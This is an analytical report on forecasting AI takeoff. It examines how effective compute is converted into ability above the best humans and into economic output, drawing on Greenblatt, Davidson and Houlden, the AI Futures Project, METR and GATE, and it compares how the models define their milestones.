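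Epoch AI questions whether better AI would quickly lead to better physical technology. It finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research. But whether superhuman AI could then build nanotechnology in a year or two depends on how hard nanotechnology is, which hardly anyone has tried to work out. An average rate of progress hides differences between fields, since batteries might improve a hundred times faster while another technology was held up by slow experiments or the need for new factories.

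Epoch AI therefore suggests choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long that AI would take to build it. The AI could be a billion systems at the level of top human experts. If these could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too, so the estimate would be useful even if nobody could model superintelligence directly. If they couldn't, the disagreement would be about what greater intelligence adds. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such work, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

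Kokotajlo's objection to GDP also applies to Cotra's measure if the fast view is right. AI could go from automating coding to superintelligence while physical technology was still improving at close to its old pace. The AI Futures Project would say takeoff was over when Cotra's measure had barely begun to rise.

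## Converting effective compute into distance above the best humans

Davidson and Houlden forecast progress in multiples of effective compute, while the AI Futures Project measures takeoff up to the point where AI is a certain distance above the best humans. To compare the two, a forecaster needs to know how much more capable AI becomes with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed an answer in Redwood Research's 2025 post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he warns is more speculative than most of his posts.

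Greenblatt's conversion applies once AI has fully automated AI research, and it covers gains from better algorithms, not from more chips. A company can use such a gain to run more copies of its AI, to run them faster or to make each one more able. He guesses that each OOM could provide all of the following at once:

- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) more ability, on the scale of a human profession

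He adds that 1.2 sounds more precise than his actual view, which is that the figure is probably a bit above 1, "with huge error bars". He later clarified that a company that put all its effort into ability might get 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM. The increase is small because some discoveries only make AI cheaper or faster, and the company can't exchange those for ability.

His median guess is that AI gains 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation. At the start of that year, a company can run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. Each copy is slightly less able than the best person, by 0.5 SD in AI research and 1 SD in other research fields. A year later there are 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SD above the median, so outside AI research each copy goes from 4 SD to

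4 + 6 × 1.2 = 11.2 SD

above the median. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limits at 7 to 9 SD, so he places this AI well outside the range of possible people. He doesn't claim that it would be proportionally more useful. In some fields, ability far beyond the best human might add little. He considers this less likely in AI research, where the best people already seem to be worth much more than the median, but he says that nobody should be confident about what happens so far outside the human range.

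### Rank or standard deviations

Greenblatt first tried measuring AI's ability by its rank among professionals. Each OOM of effective compute improves that rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th best. Once AI is the best, another 20-fold improvement makes it as good as the best person from 20 Earths. Six OOMs of effective compute improve its rank 64 million-fold, or by about 8 OOMs.

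Rank and SDs give similar results for fairly good professionals but very different ones above the best humans, because each further SD requires a bigger jump in rank than the last. The first two columns below follow Greenblatt's example of a profession of 2 million people, and the third comes from the normal curve.

| SD above the median | Position | Improvement in rank from the previous SD |
|---|---|---|
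| 1 | 300,000th | 3-fold |
| 2 | 50,000th | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63rd | 43-fold |
| 5 | Best of 2 Earths | 110-fold |
| 6 | Best of 500 Earths | 290-fold |
| 7 | Best of 400,000 Earths | 770-fold |

A gain of 1.2 SD is roughly a 20-fold improvement in rank for someone 1.5 SD above the median, so the rank and SD versions give similar results there, but it is a thousandfold improvement for someone at 5 SD. If AI starts as the 100th best in the profession, 6 OOMs of effective compute take it to about 7 SD on the rank version, compared with 11 on the SD version.

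Greenblatt uses the board game Go to explain why he prefers SDs. He imagines using 10²⁵ operations to build the best possible Go program, which he thinks would be 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. He is confident that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If each OOM let AI match the best player from a population 20 times larger, AI would need about 7 OOMs beyond the best human to reach the billion-Earth level, whereas at 1.2 SD per OOM, 3 would be enough.

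He still thinks rank may be the better guide around the level of top humans, since AI has historically taken longer to cross that range than the SD version implies. The SD version also can't be literally true at 11 SD, because no number of Earths would produce a person whose brain exceeded physical limits. It assumes that the factors that make people differ in ability keep having the same effect in AI well beyond the range possible in people.

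### The evidence for 1.2

The most direct evidence comes from exams that people also take. Greenblatt converted the percentiles of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (an admissions test for graduate schools), 1.2 on the law school admissions test and 1.9 on a calculus exam, an average of 1.2 SD. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SD per OOM. The compute estimate is rough and relies partly on what OpenAI charged for each model. GPT-4 was also close to full marks on one part of the GRE, so that part may understate its improvement.

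OpenAI's first reasoning models give a similar figure. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1. Greenblatt thinks o1 probably also used about ten times as much as o1-preview, counting only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes.

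A reader objected that leaving out the rest of training could make the estimate far too low. If o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as all its earlier training, total compute only about doubled between o1-preview and o3. That is 0.3 OOMs for 2 SD, or nearly 7 SD per OOM. Greenblatt's figure holds only if, as was argued in reply, developers had been using far too little reinforcement learning for these tasks, so that nearly all the gains came from increasing it.

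Another reader used a virology test that ranks models against human experts. Between GPT-4 Turbo and o3, OpenAI's models rose from the 43rd percentile to the 94th in less than two years, or about 0.90 SD a year. Greenblatt counts a year of progress as 1.2 OOMs of effective compute, so this rate is about 0.75 SD per OOM. The reader extended the trend and projected that models would reach 6 SD in about 2030, although the data stop at 1.55 SD.

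Evidence from outside language models suggests much higher rates. People whose brains are 12% larger score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests, and about 20 such increases make a brain ten times as large. If brain size corresponds to training compute, this implies 6 SD per OOM. (Davidson's similar extrapolation gave 120 IQ points, or 8 SD, for a tenfold larger brain.) But a model ten times as large usually trains on about ten times as much data, which takes 100 times the compute and halves the 6 SD estimate to 3 SD per OOM. Some of the link between brain size and IQ may also come from ageing or genes that affect both.

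Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly better than the best. This was a gain of about 1.9 SD for less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 SD per OOM. Greenblatt read these figures off a graph, and he notes that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast. A later version with a larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. He also thinks the rate might be closer to 1 SD per OOM if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

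He gives most weight to the language models and raises his estimate slightly based on the other evidence, which is reasonable, since he is forecasting the future of language models. But the language model results are now dated, running from GPT-3.5 to o3, which was released in April 2025. They also cover progress within the human range, while the conversion is for AI above it.

Newer tests don't measure how many SDs separate AI from humans if they compare AI with a single human standard instead of a range of people. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, but the test doesn't show by how many SDs they fell short.

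### How many OOMs the endpoints require

Combining Greenblatt's rate with the AI Futures Project's definitions gives an estimate of how far away the project's endpoints are. The arithmetic is this report's, not Greenblatt's or the project's. Both endpoints require AI's lead over the best human to be twice the best human's lead over the median.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is measured against an AI company's researchers. In one example, Greenblatt places the median employee 1.5 SD above the median of a field of 2 million people and the best few employees 4.5 SD above it, a gap of 3 SD. A SIAR must be twice that gap, or 6 SD, above the best few employees. AI starts 0.5 SD below those employees, so it has to gain 6.5 SD.

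The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) compares AI with a whole profession. If 2 million people have trained for that profession, the best of them is 5 SD above the median, and ASI must be 10 SD above the best. AI starts 1 SD below the best, so it has 11 SD to gain.

| Ability gained per OOM | OOMs to SIAR | OOMs to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 SD | 6.5 | 11 |
| 1.2 SD | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 SD | 4.6 | 7.9 |

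At 1.2 SD per OOM, the 6 OOMs in Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year would take AI past SIAR but leave it about 3 OOMs short of ASI. At 1.0 SD per OOM, the same 6 OOMs would narrowly miss SIAR, and reaching ASI would take 11 OOMs in total. Software might reach its limits before then, since Davidson and Houlden estimate that it can improve by 6 to 16 OOMs after AI takes over AI research.

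Measuring distance by rank instead of SDs would change the answer far more than choosing a different rate from the table. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers. Someone who is twice as far above the best of them, in SDs, as the best is above the median would have a rank about 10¹⁷ times better than the best. If rank improves 20-fold per OOM of effective compute, AI as good as the best researcher would need 13 more OOMs to become a SIAR. ASI would be about 35 OOMs away, far beyond any limit that Davidson and Houlden consider. Estimates that put these endpoints 5 and 9 OOMs away therefore depend on Greenblatt's preference for SDs, which he bases mainly on evidence from a board game.

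Greenblatt also suggests a method that needs neither SDs nor exams: measure how long AI takes to go from matching a company's median employee to matching its best, then assume that later gaps of the same size take the same amount of progress. If the first gap took two years, a SIAR would be another four years of progress away. But if AI crossed that gap in one calendar year while already speeding up research threefold, the gap represents three years of progress, and the SIAR is six years of progress away. These figures are hypothetical. A company could measure the real ones only once its AI had crossed the range, so the method would become useful only as takeoff begins.

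### Three gaps or one

Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's conversion to describe what a million-fold increase in effective compute might achieve. They begin with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end with 30 million "superintelligent AI researchers" thinking 120 times as fast. Each would surpass the top expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one.

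Greenblatt's example seems to give a much smaller lead for the same 6 OOMs. His AI ends about 6 SD above the best person, who is 5 SD above the median, so its lead over the best person is only about 1.2 times the best person's lead over the median.

Davidson and Houlden explain the difference in a footnote. They measure by rank, and their experts are the technical staff of leading AI companies. They assume the median expert is the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap between the median and the best is 3 OOMs of rank. Six OOMs of effective compute bring 8 OOMs of rank, which is 2.7 times that gap, and they round this to three. Greenblatt's median professional, by contrast, is the millionth best of 2 million.

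The table shows how many median-to-top gaps AI gains from 6 OOMs, separating the effect of the population from the effect of the measure.

| Median expert | By rank | By SD |
|---|---|---|
| Median of a profession of 2 million | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Median AI company employee, as Greenblatt places them (about 130,000th) | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Median AI company employee, as Davidson and Houlden place them (1,000th) | 2.7 | 4.2 |

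Most of the discrepancy comes from the choice of population. When distance is measured by rank, replacing the whole profession with Davidson and Houlden's AI company staff doubles the answer from 1.3 to 2.7. Measuring in standard deviations (SD) would have strengthened their claim, because the 1,000th best of 2 million people is already 3.3 SD above the median and less than 2 SD below the best. Greenblatt's figure is 1.2 rather than 1.4 because his AI starts 1 SD below the best person.

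"Three times the gap" is therefore a fair summary for researchers at AI companies. A reader who took "median expert" to mean the middle of a large profession would expect about twice the lead that the conversion supports. The AI's lead of 2.7 gaps over company researchers would make it a SIAR, which requires two, but a lead of 1.3 or 1.4 gaps over a whole profession would not make it an ASI.

The distance also depends on the starting level. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts at ASARA, which matches only the average researcher at an AI company, and they guess that the top expert is 100 times better in rank. If a million-fold increase starts from ASARA, the first 2 of its 8 OOMs of rank only close the gap to the top expert. The remaining 6 make two gaps, exactly enough for a SIAR. In another footnote, they accordingly put SIAR about six years of progress above ASARA, and suppose that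 ASI might take four more.

Their totals of 6 and 10 are close to the 5.4 and 9.2 OOMs calculated above, but this agreement isn't independent evidence, since both use Greenblatt's conversion. The footnote also treats twice the gap as two successive thousandfold improvements in rank. This avoids the 13 OOMs that rank would imply under the AI Futures Project's current definition, which measures the gap in SDs.

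### The route through research taste

The AI Futures Project first converts effective compute into research taste, then converts research taste into general ability. Davidson and Houlden instead express every improvement as an equivalent number of parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste, since one brilliant researcher might achieve something that no number of average ones could.

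In the December 2025 model, each OOM of effective compute moves AI a fixed number of SDs up the scale of human research taste, and each SD multiplies the value of its taste by a fixed factor. The top researcher, at 3.1 SD, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. With the model's median inputs, each doubling of effective compute produces 0.248 doublings of taste, which works out to about 1.35 SD per OOM. AI as good as the top researcher would then need about another 4.6 OOMs to become a SIAR.

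This is close to Greenblatt's rate, but both estimates draw on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various tests, and Greenblatt thanks Lifland for comments on his post. If progress through that range is a poor guide to progress above it, both estimates could be wrong. The project's figure also predates its August 2026 revision, which assumed that AI gains research taste faster.

In this model, the rate also determines whether better taste alone can make AI research keep accelerating. With the other inputs at their medians, this requires a rate above about 1.7 SD per OOM. Greenblatt's range of 1.0 to 1.4 is below that threshold, but his estimates from brains and AlphaGo Zero are above it. A forecaster who trusted the brain evidence more than the exams would therefore expect a shorter distance and accelerating progress along the way.

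The assumption that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor has little support outside the human range. Within that range, a survey of 12 people found that the gain per SD was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But the model caps taste, so the gains eventually shrink.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, presents a model that lacks this route because it doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. The paper treats the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of takeoff, and says takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

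The second step, from research taste to general ability, has even less support. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI matches top experts in general ability once its research taste is a certain number of median-to-top jumps beyond the best researcher's, a translation it calls "very rough". ASI depends on this step, but SIAR doesn't because it concerns AI research alone. An AI with extraordinary judgement about experiments could still be an ordinary lawyer, and its research taste would then make it seem much closer to ASI than it is.

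Researchers have begun to test research taste directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human experts agreed with the reference answers about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort, and the other leading models of mid-2026 did no better than chance.

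The test has only 92 pairs of proposals, all written by an AI model, and ten researchers supplied the judgements. Some of the errors may also have little to do with taste. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, and when Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 of the pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that these models were below expert level at one part of research taste, so the AI Futures Project's curve would have to start below the experts and end far above them.

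### Where human comparisons run out

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI ability relative to people, and the AI Futures Project extrapolates it to estimate when AI will automate coding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete a task that the AI is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people METR hires to provide the human completion times have about five years' experience on average.

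A horizon is a length of time, so it doesn't show where an AI stands among those people. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one commenter made what they called a wild guess that each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.7 SD. If horizons double every four months, AI would gain about 2.1 SD a year, more than twice the rate on the virology test.

The tasks also became too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set but said that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. As models approached the top of the set's difficulty range, the results depended more on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

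The same problem arose with another set of tasks in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered without writing out its reasoning. The model scored close to the maximum, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only narrow its time horizon to between 8 minutes and an hour.

Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but they cost more because METR has to pay people to complete them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would need to know whether they were rising sharply. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

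The update also included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI can thus be near the top of one scale and below human level on another, and a single number of SDs doesn't show the difference.

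Even below the ceiling, equal multiples on METR's scale represent unequal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who matched each tenfold increase to the same amount of effective compute would miss this difference.

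Differences between the people who set the human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between individuals would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. But it could be wrong too if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether METR did.

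Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

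Tests that report human percentiles have an even lower ceiling. If 1,000 people take a test, the best of them is about 3 SD above the median, and an AI that beats them all could be 4 SD above it or 15. Tests of research taste also take their correct answers from people, so on Baig and colleagues' test, an AI with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it rightly disagreed with them.

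## Converting capability into economic output

World output depends on how capable AI is, but also on buildings, machines, chips, physical work and whatever people still have to do themselves. So even a forecaster who knew exactly when AI would be able to do every cognitive task, or when it would be 15 SD above the median professional, couldn't say when world output would start growing by 30% a year. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both calculate how much AI's work adds to output, and their results depend heavily on assumptions unrelated to how capable the AI is.

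### How automated tasks become output

Both models use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work and equipment into an amount of output. With the default settings in *GATE*, it is

output = A × work^0.65 × capital^0.35

Capital here means buildings and machines other than AI hardware, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. Doubling both work and capital doubles output, while doubling work alone raises it by 57%.

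"Work" combines all the tasks in the economy, but it isn't a simple sum of them. An architect who draws plans ten times as fast doesn't get ten times as many houses built, because someone still has to lay the bricks. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, applied here to tasks instead of researchers and compute. If it is zero, the scarcest task limits the total. GATE's default is about 0.6, and users can set it anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.83. The default comes from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy, not from data on AI.

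Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks and does 100 times as much of each as people used to do. People keep doing the other 10%. GATE raises the amount of each task to the power ρ, which is 1 − 1/elasticity, takes the average over all tasks and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. With an elasticity of 0.83, ρ is −0.2, so the total amount of work is multiplied by

(0.9 × 100^−0.2 + 0.1)^−5 ≈ 50.

If capital stays the same, output then rises by a factor of 50^0.65, or about 13. The table shows the same calculation for harder substitution and for two assumptions about the people whose tasks AI takes over.

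| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced people stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (easy substitution) | 13 times | 17 times |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 7 times | 15 times |
| 0.17 (poor substitution) | 1.3 times | 6 times |

GATE offers two deliberately extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, it assumes they all move to other work immediately and without difficulty, which its developers say could make the economic effects arrive too quickly.

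If the change takes five years, a 13-fold increase in output means growth of more than 60% a year, while a 1.3-fold increase means about 6%. The AI has the same abilities in both cases, but growth passes the 30% threshold only in the first.

If AI does 100 times as much of every task, output rises 20-fold, however easily one task can substitute for another. If tasks substitute poorly and no one changes jobs, automating the first 90% of tasks raises output to only 1.3 times its original level, and automating the last 10% raises it to 20 times.

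Davidson's model also limits substitution between tasks, but it makes capital much harder to replace. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if technology and the amount of physical capital stayed the same. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two. In GATE's formula, ten times as much of every kind of work raises output 4.5-fold, and output has no ceiling. Two forecasters who agreed on the year of full automation could thus disagree about whether the economy would double the next year, just because they used different formulas.

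### Delays between ability and growth

Davidson's milestones assume that businesses could reorganise around AI within a year. Businesses might take much longer, and his growth figures don't account for this. A fourfold rise in output, Davidson's limit for cognitive labour alone, would mean average growth of 32% a year if businesses took five years to adopt AI fully, slightly above the threshold for explosive growth. If they took ten years, growth would average 15% a year and might never reach the threshold.

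AI companies also need enough chips to run the AI. GATE's rough guess is that doing one person's work on the hardest tasks for a year takes about 10²⁴ operations. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025 was about 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for 10,000 such workers, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion. In Davidson's model, a shortage of AI copies barely delays full automation, but it would matter more if AGI were easy to train and arrived early. Building more chip factories wouldn't help immediately, since a new one starts production about two years after construction begins.

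A shortage of chips would also raise the price of using AI. Davidson calculated in 2023 that renting as much computing power as a human brain has cost about $10 an hour, and he expected AI to be cheaper than people at most tasks once it could do them. But he noted that demand for chips could push the price back up, and that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run.

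Physical capital could take even longer to build up. GATE starts with $450 trillion of it and world output of $110 trillion a year. If AI had already raised output fourfold and the world kept investing 27% of it, roughly the current savings rate, capital would take about four years to double, even if output grew in step with it. This estimate allows for wear and for the extra cost of building quickly. If the world invested half of its output instead, doubling would take about two years.

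The largest gap may come from physical work, which Davidson's endpoint leaves out and GATE doesn't treat separately. GATE's developers chose not to separate it partly because nobody has good figures for the value of physical tasks or for how robots would perform them. GATE's formula can still suggest how a lack of robots might affect output. Suppose that half of all work is physical, AI can do an unlimited amount of the rest, and displaced people don't change jobs. Output would then at most double until more capital or capable robots arrived. If that doubling took five years, growth would average 15% a year, too low for either of the main thresholds. If all the displaced people took up physical work, output would roughly triple.

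Regulation has the same effect in the formula as a lack of ability. If only people may act as judges, an AI's ability to do the job better does not raise output. GATE does not include such rules, and its developers mention those for judges and lawyers as examples. Each year that such rules protect an important group of tasks can add about a year to the gap between the capability endpoint and the growth threshold, particularly if other tasks are poor substitutes.

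These delays can overlap, since a company can train its staff while it waits for robots. AI could also shorten them by designing better robots and factories, an effect GATE leaves out.

### When growth comes first

Explosive growth could also come first. With an elasticity of 0.83, automating only half of all tasks raises output about 3.2-fold in the same example, so growth could become explosive while AI was still far from Davidson's endpoint. Roughly the same happens in GATE's default run, in which people move freely to the tasks that remain. A few hard-to-automate tasks would widen the gap between explosive growth and the endpoint, because they would keep AI from reaching 100% but would not hold back output much.

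Growth is more likely to come first if the capability endpoint is superintelligence. A billion AIs that each match a good professional could transform the economy without being superintelligent. Cotra's slow view implies this order, while on her fast view the economy would pass the growth thresholds only after superintelligence. Growth could also come first if governments stopped companies from training more capable AI but let businesses use existing AI.

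### Capability and output in 2026

Recent data already show AI's abilities growing faster than its effects. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project puts the current pace at 15 points a year, and the difference between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released about 13 months apart, works out to nearly 16 points a year.

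How quickly people have adopted AI depends on what counts as adoption. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Businesses have been slower. On the same US Census question, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take nearly five more years. The share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much work AI does, since a firm can count as a user without having automated much.

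Software development offers the most detailed comparison of capability and output, because AI is unusually good at it and developers leave public records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched their work to records of the AI tools they used. They measured activity in commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

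Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan's account of the research gives a 30% increase in software releases, while the trade publication LeadDev gives 20%. LeadDev also reports that agents working alone increased lines of code by 741%, but changes submitted for review by only 65%. On four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total usage.

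They attribute the gap to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, well below GATE's default of about 0.6. If the two kinds of work combined as tasks do in GATE, a 180% rise in coding and a 30% rise in releases would imply that even unlimited coding could raise releases by only about 33%. Better coding tools would then add almost nothing to releases until AI also took over reviewing, testing and deciding what to build.

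An earlier dataset shows a smaller effect on coding itself. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. This raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier dataset doesn't separate out the newest tools, but both show that AI can write a lot of code without raising output nearly as much.

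These data come from a period when people still do essential parts of the work, which is when poor substitution limits output most. If AI took over those parts too, this limit would disappear and output could jump, as in the 90% example above. An elasticity of 0.25 is therefore evidence that growth will come late, but not that it will be gradual when it comes. Businesses may also find substitution easier after a few years of reorganising, and an estimate for software may not apply to farming or medicine.

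Nobody knows what additional share of tasks AI can do when its index score rises by 14 points, so a steady rise in the score could accompany either a steady or a sudden rise in output. The data are useful mainly for testing the assumption that businesses quickly turn new abilities into output. So far, that assumption has fit the data poorly in software, where one would expect this to happen soonest.

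### Revenue as a measure of capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project linked the same index to money. It compared the leading AI developer's score with its annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, or

change in revenue = 10^(points gained / 15).

Revenue grows tenfold each year at 15 points a year, and 8.6-fold at Epoch's 14 points. The project uses this relationship to estimate when its automated coder will arrive, by guessing how much revenue a company would have by then. It gives more weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding.

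The relationship is based on a few years in which AI's abilities, customer numbers and chip supply all grew together, so we can't tell from them how much revenue would have grown if only the abilities had improved. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how a company splits its computing power between serving customers and research. Even with those held constant, the relationship might have a different shape. The project therefore doesn't simply extend the past trend. Its median estimates for current revenue growth are five- to sevenfold a year, which at 15 points a year means a tenfold increase for every 18 to 21 points.

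Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post suggested other reasons revenue might not track AI ability. Competition between companies with similar AI could push prices down while abilities kept improving. Revenue could also rise without any improvement in ability if it came from trial projects or from customers whose purchases the sellers had financed. The commenters gave no figures for how much revenue comes from these sources.

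The past trend can't continue for long. If the leading developer earns $50 billion a year now, on this trend it would earn $500 billion after 15 more points, $5 trillion after 30, and $50 trillion after 45, which is nearly half of current world output. At the current pace, gaining 45 points would take three years.

The same example shows that revenue growth can be a poor guide to economic growth. If every dollar of revenue were a dollar of new output, the first tenfold increase would add only 0.4% to world output and the second about 4%. Only the third would push growth above 30%, and only if the relationship still held at a thousand times the starting revenue. Revenue can also differ from the value of new output. A firm that pays for AI instead of wages may produce no more than before, while another may gain far more than it pays.

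Converting spending into a share of automated tasks is no more reliable. In its 2023 summary of Davidson's work, Open Philanthropy cites estimates that the AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion, at most about 0.1% of world output, and infers that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. GATE's developers note that spending on computing had reached 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, and use their production function to infer that computers had automated about 10% of tasks. The estimates differ partly because GATE's covers all computing, not just AI, and partly because of the production function. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automated tasks become cheap, and a large share of tasks can account for little spending.

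Revenue could be least informative during takeoff. A company whose AI was rapidly improving its own software might use most of its chips for research and delay selling its newest models. Its revenue could then level off just as its AI was improving fastest, and anyone relying on the past relationship between revenue and capability would conclude that progress had stalled.

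## Putting different models' forecasts on one scale

Nobody can yet reliably convert between ability, effective compute and economic output, so a fair comparison of takeoff forecasts starts with what each model measured. The table gives the conditions behind each model's best-known result.

| Model | Start | End | Compute | Statistic | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | Grows, as spending rises and chips improve | Median, if AGI arrives by 2100 | About 3 years |
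| Davidson's estimate beyond AGI (2023) | AGI | AI "very significantly" above humans | Roughly fixed in the main argument | Best guess | Less than a year |
| AI 2027 forecast (April 2025) | SC, in March 2027 | ASI | Fixed for training | Median | About 1 year |
| Forethought's model (August 2025) | ASARA | None | Fixed | Chance of a given amount of progress in the fastest year | 60% for 3 years' worth, 20% for 10 |
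| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | AC | ASI | Grows | Chance of finishing within a given time | 26% for 1 year, 43% for 3 |
| GATE (2025) | None | AI could do all economically useful work | Grows with investment | One path for each set of assumptions | No duration |

The six rows come from three overlapping groups. Davidson made the first two estimates and co-wrote Forethought's. The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model share authors. Epoch AI built GATE. It also coded the Full Takeoff Model and ran its simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Agreement between two rows is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

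Even specialists describe the endpoints differently. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra says world output is the central measure in Davidson's report, Christiano's post and GATE. The abstract Open Philanthropy published for Davidson's report, however, defines the question as the time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson estimates at three years.

### Which milestones come first

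The definitions settle the order of some milestones and leave others open.

| Milestones | Order |
|---|---|
| AC and SC | AC comes no later, because it has to meet a weaker efficiency requirement |
| AC, SAR and SIAR (December definitions) | In that order, because a SAR and a SIAR must both also qualify as an AC |
| TED-AI and ASI | TED-AI comes no later, unless the first ASI is too expensive to run in enough copies |
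| SC and ASARA | Open, because an SC codes better but may be worse at coming up with ideas |
| SIAR and TED-AI | Open, because a SIAR only has to be good at AI research |
| TED-AI and Davidson's 100% | Open, because TED-AI needs more skill but at fewer jobs |

Davidson's endpoint is closer to TED-AI than to ASI. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SD above the median. AI could reach Davidson's 100% mark while doing its weakest tasks no better than an ordinary professional (about 0 SD), whereas TED-AI would need about 5 SD and ASI about 15.

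An AI could reach either TED-AI or Davidson's endpoint without reaching the other. An AI that matched ordinary professionals at everything would reach Davidson's endpoint but wouldn't qualify as TED-AI. An AI that outdid the top experts in 95% of remote jobs but was useless at the rest would qualify as TED-AI without reaching Davidson's endpoint. In principle, even ASI could arrive before Davidson's 100%, since the December definition also allows it to fall short in 5% of remote jobs.

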